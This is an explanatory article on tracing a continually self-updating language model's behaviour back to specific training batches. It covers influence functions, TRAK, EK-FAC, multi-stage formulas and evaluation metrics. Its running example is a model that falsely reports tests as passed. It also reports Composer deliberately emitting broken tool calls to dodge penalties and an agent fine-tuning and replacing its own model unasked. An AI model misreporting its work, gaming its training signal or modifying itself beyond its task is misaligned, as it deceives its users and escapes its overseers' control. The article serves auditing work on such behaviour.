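# Attributing a model's later behavior to specific training examples across sequential updates

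## What it means to trace a behavior to one update among many

Training-data attribution estimates how much each piece of training data contributed to something a trained model does. Developers use it to find the mislabeled photographs behind an image classifier's mistakes, or the documents from which a language model picked up a false claim. The classical methods assume a single training run on a fixed dataset, but developers now keep training some language models after release in a long series of small updates. In a few research systems, the model writes the training text for each update itself. If a continually updated model starts to behave badly, its operators will want to know which update is responsible, perhaps months after that update took place.

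### Models that update themselves

A language model is in effect a very large formula for predicting text, and its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of an already trained model by training it on more text. People normally choose that text, but *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents a system named SEAL in which the model writes it.

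The model reads a short factual passage and writes a list of implications, which the researchers call a self-edit. A training program fine-tunes the model on the self-edit. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and the share of correct answers becomes the reward. An outer loop uses that reward to train the model to write better self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five self-edits and the researchers kept the one that scored best. They then trained the model to produce text like the 50 they kept. After two rounds, a model with 7 billion weights answered 47.0% of the questions correctly when it had trained on its own self-edits, compared with 33.5% when it had trained on the passages alone and 46.3% when it had trained on implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

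Zhang and Li (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Editing* that SEAL discards the adapted weights after each episode, so only the skill of writing self-edits carries over. Zweiger and colleagues also tried keeping the updates over a sequence of eight passages, and accuracy on the earlier passages slowly declined as later updates were added.

Studies from the second half of 2026 each fill part of this gap. Zhang and Li had a 27-billion-weight model edit itself over five generations and merged each successful edit before the next generation began, so the changes accumulated. Accuracy on the math problems used to accept or reject edits rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. But their model writes small programs that alter the weights directly, with no training step, so an auditor would have to trace a behavior to an edit rather than a batch of data. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan,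 He and colleagues, 2026) reports a 6.6-point gain from a similar method that started every session from the original weights.

*PAPER2LLM++* (Pu, Zhao and Yin, 2026) describes a system that trains a model on a sequence of fine-tuning sets. A different, larger model writes the sets from a stream of research papers about model failures, and the system keeps an update only if it helps without doing much damage elsewhere. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how fast an early update fades in such a sequence. After five later updates, their model retained 19.3% of what it had first learned, or 84.8% if each later update also included a sample of the earlier material.

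Cursor, a company that sells a coding assistant, already retrains its Composer model on users' interactions with it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a new version as often as every five hours. At that rate, 200 updates take about six weeks. Cursor controls these updates. In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, by contrast, a coding agent doing routine maintenance fine-tuned and replaced the model that powered it, without being told to train anything.

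None of these systems combines writing its own training data, keeping every update and running for hundreds of rounds. But each has been done in some system, and there is no obvious obstacle to doing all three in one.

### Two hundred updates, one cause

Suppose a language model has applied 200 updates to itself. For each update, it wrote a batch of 100 training examples, and a training program adjusted its weights on that batch. Call the original weights θ₀ and the weights after update *k* θₖ, so the current model is θ₂₀₀. After the last update, someone notices that the model reports software tests as passed when it has not run them. The cause is batch 37, from 163 updates earlier, in which some examples end with "All tests pass" but show no test being run. The operators do not know this, but they have a log of all 200 batches and some saved copies of the weights.

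In the example, a single batch caused the behavior, but this may not be true in real cases. Jackson and colleagues describe a case where the cause was a rule that applied to every batch. Composer began to emit deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training pipeline discarded examples with broken calls and so never penalized them. A search for one responsible batch would probably have found nothing that stood out.

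### What happens inside an update

The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. For text, it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the words that actually came next. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. An optimizer step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets how far.

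With a single weight, the arithmetic fits on one line. Let the loss be (*w* − 3)² and let *w* start at 1. The gradient there is 2(1 − 3) = −4. With a learning rate of 0.1 the step takes *w* to 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4, and the loss drops from 4 to 2.56. For a whole model, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, write the plainest version of the rule, stochastic gradient descent, as

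θ_new = θ − (η / B) · Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ)

where η is the learning rate, *B* the number of examples in the minibatch (the small group that the program uses for one step), and ∇L(zᵢ, θ) the gradient of the loss on example zᵢ at the current weights. If the program goes through each batch of 100 examples ten times, in minibatches of ten, one update takes 100 steps and the full history takes 20,000.

Attribution is difficult mostly because each gradient is computed at the current weights. Batch 37 moved the weights, so every later gradient differed slightly from what it would otherwise have been, even on examples unrelated to software tests. Batch 37's effect on θ₂₀₀ is therefore its original change to the weights plus all the differences that change caused over the next 16,300 steps.

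How long an update's shift in the weights lasts depends partly on the curvature of the loss. Where the loss curves steeply, a shift raises it sharply, and further training on similar data soon pulls the weights back. A shift in a flat direction can last a long time. The second derivative measures this curvature. In the one-weight example it is 2, so the gradient changes by 2 for each unit that *w* moves. With many weights, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, which has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian has 49 quintillion entries, which is too many to store, so every practical method approximates it.

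A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in the training run. A good checkpoint also includes the optimizer state, because optimizers such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients, and a run resumed without them will take different steps.

### Attribution as a comparison between two models

Saying that batch 37 caused the behavior is a claim about the model that would have resulted from training without batch 37. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) formalizes this in three steps: choose a weight for each training example, run the learning algorithm, and evaluate the result with a measurement function that returns a single number. Attribution then means predicting that number from the weights given to the examples.

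To compare models on the behavior "reports tests that it never ran", the operators first need to measure it as a number, for instance the log-probability of the reply "All tests pass" to a fixed prompt in which no test has run. Suppose θ₂₀₀ scores −2.0, a probability of about 13.5%. The operators then go back to checkpoint 36, skip update 37, and apply batches 38 to 200 exactly as logged, in the same order and with the same learning rates. If the resulting model scores −6.0, a probability of about 0.25%, the effect of batch 37 on this measurement is −2.0 − (−6.0) = 4.0, or a roughly 55-fold increase in the probability of the reply.

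This comparison model is the fixed-log counterfactual, which omits batch 37 and keeps everything later in the log as recorded. Batch 37 partly shaped that later log, since a model trained without it would have written somewhat different text from batch 38 on. The regenerated counterfactual is a separate quantity that accounts for this difference.

An update can be left out in more than one way. Ilyas and Engstrom remove an example by multiplying its loss by zero, which keeps the optimizer step in place. Skipping the update gives a slightly different model under Adam, because Adam's running averages move the weights even when the new gradient is zero. Subtracting update 37's weight change from θ₂₀₀ is quick, but it doesn't show what the model would have been without that update, because the 163 later updates all started from weights that included the change.

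A batch can also matter even if removing it changes little. If batches 37 and 90 were each enough to teach the behavior, removing either one alone would leave it in place, so both would get an effect near zero. The comparison still soundly defines what one batch contributed given all the others, but people often want something looser when they ask for "the cause".

### The price of retraining for every batch

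If the operators already suspect batch 37, the test is practical because they only need to redo the 163 updates after it, fewer than the 200 in the original run. Without a suspect, they must test all 200 batches. Leaving out batch *k* means redoing the 200 − *k* updates after it, so testing every batch takes 19,900 updates, about a hundred times the original run, even with a checkpoint saved before every update.

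Whether the full sweep would take too long depends on the model. Zweiger and colleagues needed 30 to 45 seconds to fine-tune on one self-edit and evaluate the result. With updates that small, the sweep would take seven to ten days on their two GPUs, which a determined team could manage. Cursor's update cycle takes five hours, much of it spent collecting user data and running evaluations, which a replay from the log could skip. But even at half an hour per update, the sweep would take more than thirteen months on the same hardware, and by then the model would be long out of use.

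Retraining to score single examples multiplies the computation again. This is usually called leave-one-out retraining, and Bae and colleagues define an example's score as the measurement after training without it minus the measurement after training with everything. Scoring the 20,000 examples in the log this way would take about two million updates, or two to three years at SEAL's speed. Another approach is to retrain on random subsets and fit a score for every example to the outcomes. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats this approach as a kind of oracle, accurate but usually impractical, since it may need tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models. Researchers are therefore interested in methods that estimate the outcome of retraining without doing it.

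### This model, or models like it

Two training runs on identical data rarely produce identical models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples may differ. Programs make these choices with a random number generator, and the number that initializes it, called the seed, determines them. The question "what if batch 37 had been missing?" can therefore be about what this particular model would have been with every random choice unchanged, or about what this kind of training would produce on average over many seeds.

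Suppose the operators retrain without batch 37 five times, once with the recorded order of examples and four times with new shuffles, and get −6.0, −5.2, −2.4, −5.8 and −5.6. The answer for the model they actually have is −6.0, from the run with the recorded order, while the average over all five runs is −5.0. In the third run the behavior still appeared, nearly as strongly as in the deployed model, presumably because that order increased the effect of something in the other batches.

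Ilyas and Engstrom put the difference into a formula. Let *f* be the true measurement after retraining, which varies with the seed, and let *f̂* be a method's prediction. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

A better method can shrink the first part. The second part is the scatter between seeds, which no method that looks only at the data can reduce. In the five runs above it is 1.76, so even a perfect prediction of the average would typically miss an individual run by about 1.3. Fixing the random choices makes the second part zero, so an exact answer becomes possible in principle. Ilyas and Engstrom call this setting single-model attribution, and their method, MAGIC, targets it.

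Someone auditing a deployed model needs to answer the single-model question, because users interact with θ₂₀₀ rather than an average over the models the same recipe could have produced. A developer deciding whether to reuse the data recipe should care about the average. The two questions are easy to confuse, partly because much of the literature defines attribution in terms of the average without emphasizing it. Bae and colleagues, for instance, define a score as an expectation over random choices. Ilyas and Engstrom note that a near-perfect single-model method can also answer the average question if one repeats it over many seeds. The reverse is not possible, because the average does not determine the result for an individual run.

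### Grading an attribution method

A method's scores can be checked against leave-one-out retraining, but the effect of one example is so small that it is hard to measure. If the effect of batch 37 were spread evenly over its 100 examples, each would account for 0.04, while the variance between seeds is 1.76. Measuring an average difference of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.02 would take 8,800 training runs with the example and 8,800 without it. Fixing the seed removes the variation between seeds, but the result then holds for only one shuffle, and rounding errors may produce an equally large difference between two nominally identical runs. An effect the size of a whole harmful batch is much easier to detect.

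Researchers therefore usually remove many examples at once. To compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced, researchers retrain the model on equal-sized random subsets of the training data and record the measurement for each. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores it gave to the data in that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the measurements. It is 1 if the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order and around 0 if it does no better than chance.

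Take a miniature history of four batches, in which B plays the part of batch 37. A method has scored them A: +0.1, B: +3.0, C: +0.5, D: −0.4, where a positive score means that the batch makes the false report more likely. Five retrainings on two batches each might come out like this:

| Batches kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measurement after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
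| B, C | 3.5 | 1 | −2.3 | 2 |
| A, B | 3.1 | 2 | −2.0 | 1 |
| B, D | 2.6 | 3 | −2.9 | 3 |
| A, C | 0.6 | 4 | −6.1 | 5 |
| A, D | −0.3 | 5 | −5.6 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 1 in four rows and agree in the fifth. Spearman's formula for *n* subsets is 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where *d* is the difference in rank, and here it gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The method ranks B, the batch that matters, correctly, and the correlation is 0.2 below 1 because of small differences among the other batches.

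Five subsets are far too few in practice. Park and colleagues find 100 to 500 retrained models sufficient, given enough test cases to average over. Bae and colleagues use 100 subsets and retrain on each 5 to 100 times to average out the effect of the seed, so one experiment takes 500 to 10,000 models. Their version of the score measures how well a method predicts average behavior across training runs, but the same procedure can test predictions about a single model if all random choices are fixed.

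An LDS depends only on how a method ranks the subsets, so multiplying all the method's scores by a thousand would leave it unchanged. A high LDS therefore doesn't show how far the false reports would fall if batch 37 were removed. Dropping half the data, as in the table, is also a much larger change than dropping one batch in 200, and a method may predict the effects of one better than the other. Ilyas and Engstrom remove a random 1% at a time, which is much closer to the auditor's case. The published figure is normally an average over many test queries, so it can be high even when the method fails on the one behavior the auditor needs to explain.

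## Influence functions computed at the final model

An influence function uses derivatives to estimate the effect of retraining. The method comes from robust statistics, which studies how much a few bad observations can distort an estimate. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) expressed an observation's influence as a derivative, the rate at which the estimate changes as that observation gains weight. Statisticians applied the idea to small regressions, one with 24 data points and ten parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied the method to neural networks.

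### From one example's weight to a score

Suppose a model trains on N examples until it reaches the weights θ* that minimize J(θ), the average loss over all of them. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε. The new optimum, θ*(ε), minimizes

J(θ) + ε · L(z, θ)

Setting ε to −1/N cancels the share that z already has in the average, which amounts to removing it.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every ε

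∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0

Let Δ = θ*(ε) − θ* be the shift in the weights. If Δ is small, the gradient of J at the new optimum is approximately its gradient at the old optimum plus HΔ, where H is the Hessian of J. The gradient at the old optimum is zero, because θ* minimizes J. If we also drop the terms that contain both ε and Δ, which are much smaller, the equation becomes HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and so

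Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Multiplying by the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ is the many-weight version of dividing by the curvature. The last step goes from weights to behavior. A small shift Δ changes the measurement *f* by the product of its gradient with Δ, so the rate of change per unit of ε is

influence of z on *f* = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The score combines a query gradient, an inverse Hessian and a training gradient. If *f* is the log-probability of "All tests pass", a positive score means the example makes the false report more likely. Multiplying the score by −1/N gives the predicted effect of removing the example. The estimate is linear in ε, so a batch's score is the sum of its examples' scores.

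For a model with one weight *w*, the loss ½(*w* − z)² and the data points 2, 3, 3 and 8, the optimum is the mean, 4, and the curvature is 1. At *w* = 4 the gradient on the last data point is 4 − 8 = −4, so Δ = −ε × (−4) = 4ε. With ε = −1/4, the formula predicts that removing the 8 will lower *w* by 1, to 3. The true answer is the mean of the other three points, 2.67. The predicted change is in the right direction but only three quarters of the true size, because the formula still uses the curvature of all four points. With 1,000 data points, the predicted change would be too small by only 0.1%.

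Adding a second weight shows what the inverse Hessian does. Let the curvature be 4 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second, and let the query gradient be (1, 1). Example A has the gradient (−2, 0) and example B has (0, −0.5). Multiplying the gradients directly would give A a score of 2 and B a score of 0.5, but the inverse Hessian divides by the curvature, so A scores 2/4 = 0.5 and B scores 0.5/0.1 = 5. B ranks higher because it affects a weight that the rest of the data constrains only weakly.

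Koh and Liang checked the formula against retraining. For a digit classifier with 7,840 parameters and a loss with a single minimum, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small neural network that had not finished converging, the correlation was still 0.86.

They also tried a case similar to the search for batch 37. From the records of 20,000 diabetic patients, they removed 20 of the 24 children, leaving four, three of whom had returned to hospital. A model trained on the remaining records made wrong predictions about many other children. When they scored each training record's influence on one of these errors, each of the four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Conditions were close to ideal for the formula because the model was a logistic regression with 127 inputs, trained once.

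### Making the inverse Hessian affordable

Koh and Liang estimate that forming and inverting the Hessian takes about np² + p³ operations for n examples and p weights. With 7 billion weights, the p³ term alone is over 10²⁹. They avoid forming the full matrix by computing the product H⁻¹∇f once for each query and multiplying it by each training gradient.

Even this product takes work. One way to get it is an iterative algorithm called LiSSA, which starts from the query gradient v and repeats

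r ← v + (I − H) r

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Each round costs about as much as a gradient. With one weight, a curvature of 0.5 and v = 1, the sequence runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approaches 2, which is 1/0.5. Flat directions are much slower. With a curvature of 0.001 the right answer is 1,000, and after 1,000 rounds the sequence has reached only 633.

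#### Damping

Neural networks cause a further problem, because their loss is rarely a neat bowl around the final weights. In a perfectly flat direction, the formula divides by zero. If training stopped early, the loss may curve downward in some directions, and the negative curvature gives the corresponding part of the score the wrong sign. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. For examples A and B, it has this effect:

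| Damping λ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

With heavy damping, A overtakes B, which restores the ranking from the raw gradients. The choice of λ can therefore decide which example looks responsible.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix G and adds damping. G is computed by treating the network's outputs as a linear function of the weights near their current values, which rules out negative curvature. The resulting score is meaningful even if the network never reached an optimum. It estimates how the final weights would move if one added the example while penalizing any departure from the current weights and outputs, but an auditor would rather know what the model would have been if it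 had never trained on the example.

#### EK-FAC

G is as large as the Hessian, so Grosse and colleagues approximate it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. Within a layer, the gradient for each weight is the value of one input times the derivative of the loss with respect to one output. If the inputs and output derivatives were independent, the block could be computed from two much smaller matrices, one describing how the inputs vary together and the other doing the same for the output derivatives. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the two matrices have 34 million entries in total, compared with 281 trillion in the full block, and inverting the block only requires inverting these two matrices.

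The independence assumption doesn't really hold, so EK-FAC corrects for this. The two small matrices define as many directions in weight space as the layer has weights. EK-FAC keeps these directions but remeasures the average squared gradient along each one. Damping is then easy, since it only adds λ to each measured value.

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application was to a vision model with 300 million. They computed influence only through the weights in the multilayer perceptrons, which make up most of a transformer, and treated the attention weights as fixed. Computing the training gradients then took the most compute, because scanning the full pretraining corpus takes as much compute as pretraining. They therefore searched only part of the corpus, in some cases the 10,000 passages whose distinctive words overlapped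 most with the query's.

The operators in the running example would not need such a filter. Training used each example in their log ten times, so scoring every example once takes about a tenth as many gradient computations as training did.

#### TRAK

TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, shrinks the gradients instead. It multiplies each one by a random matrix, which turns a list of billions of numbers into a list of perhaps a few thousand. A classical theorem guarantees that such projections approximately preserve the products between gradients. If φ(z) is the shortened gradient of example z and Φ is the table of all the shortened training gradients, the score of example i on a query q is

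φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(zᵢ) · (1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer on that training example. The matrix to invert has only a few thousand rows. The last factor gives almost no credit to an example that the model already predicts with near certainty.

Park and colleagues average the scores over several models trained on random subsets of the data and set the smallest scores to zero. On image classifiers and a small language classifier, the resulting scores predicted the effects of retraining about as well as scores fitted to thousands of retrained models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. But averaging over models makes TRAK's scores describe the training recipe rather than θ₂₀₀ itself. The operators could instead average over checkpoints from their own run, which Park and colleagues suggest as a way to reduce computation.

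#### How close the approximations come

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several of these methods in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*. They used a language model with about 1.6 million weights in the layers they scored. For each of ten test passages, they ranked 500 training passages. Their reference was conjugate gradient, an iterative solver that took about 15 minutes per query.

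| Method | Rank correlation with the reference | Setup time | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.612 | 1.2 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| LiSSA | 0.518 | none | 1.25 hours |
| Gradients multiplied directly | 0.219 | none | 5.8 seconds |
| TRAK | 0.013 | 18.6 hours | 0.05 seconds |

EK-FAC was more accurate than LiSSA and much faster. But the reference is itself a solution of the influence formula, so 0.612 measures only how closely EK-FAC reproduces the formula, not whether the formula predicts the results of retraining. The comparison is also unfair to TRAK, which is designed to estimate the average result of retraining. When Park and colleagues tested against retrained models, TRAK did much better than influence functions.

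### Why the score ignores when an example appeared

Every quantity in the influence formula is computed at the final weights, so reordering the log would not change any score. If the same example appeared in batch 37 and in batch 190, both appearances would have the same gradient at θ₂₀₀ and therefore the same score, even though 163 updates followed the first and only ten followed the second.

The derivation also requires θ* to minimize the average loss over all the data. Bae and colleagues point out that, for a model trained in stages, the final weights must therefore be optimal for the early data as well as the late data. Forgetting violates this condition because later training raises the loss on earlier examples.

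The error can be large, as the one-weight model shows. Suppose the first update trains on a single data point, 0, until *w* reaches 0, and the second trains on a single data point, 4, until *w* reaches 4. Without the first update, *w* would still end at 4, so the true effect of the first data point is zero. The influence formula, applied to both points together, uses a curvature of 1 and a gradient of 4 − 0 = 4 for the first point. It predicts that removing this point would raise *w* by ½ × 4 = 2, to 6. The formula's derivation assumes that the average gradient at the final weights is zero, but here it is 2.

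In this example, the first data point gets a high score because the model has forgotten it. An old data point's gradient tends to be larger when the final model does worse on it. An early batch that the model has forgotten can therefore look more influential than one that still affects the model.

### A formula for two stages

Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, worked out a version for models that pretrain on one dataset and then fine-tune on another. If fine-tuning always ran to a unique optimum, pretraining would have no effect on the result, just as the first data point had none in the example above. In practice, fine-tuning a neural network usually ends near where it started. Chen and colleagues represent this with a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights. In the notation of Bao and colleagues, who extended the method to large language models,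 the fine-tuned weights θ₂ minimize

L₂(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ₁‖²

where L₂ is the fine-tuning loss, θ₁ the pretrained weights and ‖θ − θ₁‖ the distance between the two sets of weights. The proximity term α sets how strongly the starting point holds the weights back. The actual training program has no such term. It stands in for the fact that fine-tuning takes a limited number of steps.

The effect of a pretraining example can now be followed through both stages. Giving it extra weight ε shifts the pretrained weights by Δ₁ = −ε H₁⁻¹∇L₁(z, θ₁), as before. At the fine-tuned optimum, the gradient of the penalized loss is zero:

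∇L₂(θ₂) + α(θ₂ − θ₁) = 0

If θ₁ moves by Δ₁, then θ₂ must move by some Δ₂ that keeps this true, so H₂Δ₂ + α(Δ₂ − Δ₁) = 0. Solving for Δ₂ gives

Δ₂ = α(H₂ + αI)⁻¹ Δ₁

Fine-tuning multiplies the earlier shift by α(H₂ + αI)⁻¹. In a direction with curvature *h*, this is α/(*h* + α), the share of the shift that survives. With α = 0.1, half of a shift survives where the curvature is 0.1, but only 2.4% where it is 4. The full score contains two inverse Hessians:

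influence of z on *f* = −α ∇f(θ₂)ᵀ (H₂ + αI)⁻¹ H₁⁻¹ ∇L₁(z, θ₁)

The training gradient is taken at θ₁, the model just after it learned the example, so later forgetting no longer distorts it. To compute this gradient, the operators need a checkpoint from that time.

#### The missing α

Bao and colleagues omit the leading α from the formula in their main text. They derive it in their appendix, then drop it because a positive constant cannot change how pretraining examples rank against each other. They also alternate between α and 2α in the appendix because they sometimes write the penalty without the ½, but this only rescales α. Chen and colleagues write the penalty without the ½ throughout and keep the corresponding factor of 2α.

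Leaving α out is harmless if all the candidates come from pretraining, but it matters when they come from different stages. The influence of a fine-tuning example x is −∇f(θ₂)ᵀ(H₂ + αI)⁻¹∇L₂(x, θ₂), which has no leading α, so omitting α from the pretraining scores makes them too large by a factor of 1/α compared with the fine-tuning scores. Bao and colleagues use values of α no greater than 10⁻⁴, so the factor is at least 10,000.

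#### Tests of the two-stage formula

Chen and colleagues trained small image networks to tell birds from frogs and fine-tuned them on eight other classes, then repeated both stages, leaving out a different pretraining image each time. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.62 when fine-tuning left the shared layers frozen, and 0.40 when it updated those layers, as the 200 updates do. At 0.40, the predictions are informative but a weak basis for attributing a change to one particular image. Noise in the retraining probably explains some of the mismatch between predicted and actual changes. In a similar test on handwritten digits, leaving out the inverse Hessians lowered the correlation from 0.47 to 0.17, so they seem worth computing.

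Bao and colleagues checked the assumption that fine-tuned weights stay close to the pretrained ones. In two pairs of public models, the distance between them was at most 8% of the norm (overall length) of the pretrained weights. This makes the penalty plausible for a single round of fine-tuning, but it does not show that α/(*h* + α) is the right share to keep. The right share depends on how far the weights move in each direction during training.

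They also tested whether the scores could find the source of a fact. They asked the fine-tuned model BLOOMZ-560m questions such as where a person was born, and ranked a few hundred candidate sentences for each question. Some candidates stated the fact, while others only shared words with the question or contained the same answer. With damping of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸, the two-stage formula beat the ordinary influence function, a keyword search and two simpler similarity measures, though even its best results were far from perfect. With damping of 10⁻⁴, it did about as well as multiplying the gradients directly.

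Part of the difficulty was that the model had the right answer among its top three guesses for only 46% of the questions. The test also gives an auditor only indirect evidence, because a sentence can state a fact without being the reason the model learned it. In another trial, a 3-billion-parameter model gave China as the origin of fortune cookies. The Wikipedia article with the highest score was on the right topic but can hardly explain the wrong answer, because it states that the cookies are not a tradition in China and describes a similar cookie from 19th-century Kyoto.

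### From two stages to two hundred

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Bao and colleagues go beyond two stages. Their algebra extends to longer sequences, but the extension is an extrapolation that neither paper makes, and it has no experiments behind it. Suppose that each update minimizes the loss on its own batch plus the same penalty on distance from the previous weights. Each later update *j* then multiplies an earlier shift by

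Pⱼ = α(Hⱼ + αI)⁻¹

where Hⱼ is the Hessian of the loss on batch *j*. For an example z in batch 37, the influence on θ₂₀₀ becomes

−∇f(θ₂₀₀)ᵀ P₂₀₀ P₁₉₉ … P₃₈ (H₃₇ + αI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₃₇)

The calculation is simpler for a whole batch. Skipping update 37 means starting update 38 from θ₃₆ instead of θ₃₇, and if the operators saved both checkpoints they know the difference exactly. The estimated effect of the batch is then

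∇f(θ₂₀₀)ᵀ P₂₀₀ P₁₉₉ … P₃₈ (θ₃₇ − θ₃₆)

Both expressions estimate the fixed-log counterfactual. Unlike the ordinary influence function, they depend on when the batch appeared, because an earlier batch is followed by more factors (163 for batch 37 and 10 for batch 190).

The leading α is now essential. With α = 10⁻⁴, leaving it out of every factor would inflate batch 37 relative to batch 190 by 10⁶¹², and the ranking would reflect little except age. With α in place, the surviving share of a shift depends on the curvature in its direction. If that curvature is the same in every later update, the shares are:

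| Curvature | After 1 later update | After 10 | After 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 × α | 99.9% | 99.0% | 85% |
| 0.01 × α | 99.0% | 90.5% | 20% |
| 0.1 × α | 90.9% | 38.6% | 0.00002% |
| equal to α | 50% | 0.1% | practically 0 |

On this model, whatever remains of batch 37's direct change to the weights after 163 updates lies almost entirely in very flat directions, where damping and errors in the approximate Hessian matter most.

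The estimate is also very sensitive to α, which can't be read from a training log. In the second row of the table, halving α lowers the share left after 163 updates from 20% to 4%. SOURCE, the method Bae and colleagues propose for multi-stage training, avoids this problem by using the learning rates and number of steps, which the operators have on record.

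## How far influence scores can be trusted in language models

The formulas for two or more stages all build on the ordinary influence score, so it matters how good that score is after a single training run. Researchers have disagreed about this since 2020, first for small networks and later for language models. Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the scores with.

### The fragility debate

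Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, started with a network so small that they could compute its Hessian exactly. It had one hidden layer of five units and sorted iris flowers into species. To measure an example's true effect, they removed it and continued training from the existing weights. The estimated and true effects had a rank correlation of 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, and 0.51 when they trained it without. The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as they widened a network from 8 units to 50, and it was lower in deeper networks than in shallow ones.

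The accuracy of the scores also varied from one test example to another. On ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, the retraining results were themselves noisy, which might explain a poor match there. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) investigated this possibility. They tested influence functions on models that meet the theory's assumptions, then re-examined the metrics and retraining procedures of the earlier experiments. They concluded that these procedures may have caused the apparent fragility.

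### The proximal Bregman response

Bae, Ng and colleagues had already offered another explanation in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). They argued that influence scores are fairly accurate estimates of a different quantity from the one that leave-one-out retraining measures.

Leave-one-out retraining starts from fresh weights, whereas an influence function describes small changes around the weights the model already has. Damping adds a penalty for moving away from those weights. The formula also assumes that training has converged, which it usually hasn't. Bae and colleagues call the resulting differences gaps rather than errors, because each comes from a difference in what is being computed. The first-order approximation and the inexact solution for the inverse Hessian do cause errors, but the gaps accounted for most of the mismatch between influence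 estimates and retraining on all the neural networks they tried, from small regressions to a two-layer language model.

Building the same changes into the question gives a quantity that they named the proximal Bregman response. It starts from the trained weights θˢ and looks for the weights θ that minimize

(1/N) Σ D(θ, θˢ; zᵢ) − (1/N) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The D in the first term is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new model's prediction on a training example is from the old model's and is zero when the two agree. For the usual losses, minimizing this term amounts to training on the old model's predictions instead of the original labels. Minimizing the second term raises the loss on z, the example to remove, and the third term penalizes distance from the old weights. The proximal Bregman response is how the finished model would change if it were made to forget one example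 while its behavior otherwise changed as little as possible.

The one-weight model with the data points 2, 3, 3 and 8 shows why the proximal Bregman response differs from retraining. The optimum is *w* = 4, but suppose training stopped early, at *w* = 3. If we remove the 8 and train to the end, *w* falls by only 0.33, to 2.67, because finishing the training would by itself have raised *w* by 1. The proximal Bregman response leaves out this extra training. Without damping, it minimizes ½(*w* − 3)² − ⅛(*w* − 8)², which gives *w* = 1.33, a fall of 1.67. The influence formula predicts a fall of 1.25. The weights of two fully trained models, one with the 8 and one without, differ by 1.33.

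To compare the alternatives, Bae and colleagues trained five networks to recognize handwritten digits and removed 20 random training examples from each, one at a time. These are the correlations between the influence estimates and the change in test loss, measured in three ways:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
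| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty removals are too few to conclude much from any single figure in the retraining columns, but those columns clearly differ from the last one. In some networks, the match is weaker for rankings than for sizes. For LeNet, the rank correlation with the proximal Bregman response was only 0.52.

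This account is now standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, introduces the proximal Bregman response as the way to avoid the classical formula's unrealistic assumptions. Bae and colleagues seem right that it serves many of the purposes people use influence functions for, such as finding mislabeled examples. It is less useful for finding out what caused a behavior, because it leaves out how a training example affected the training that followed. Grosse and colleagues expect their scores to miss large reorganizations inside a network during training for the same reason. They checked the scores against the proximal Bregman response and left open how well that response captures what happens in training.

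### Harmful data and backdoors in fine-tuned models

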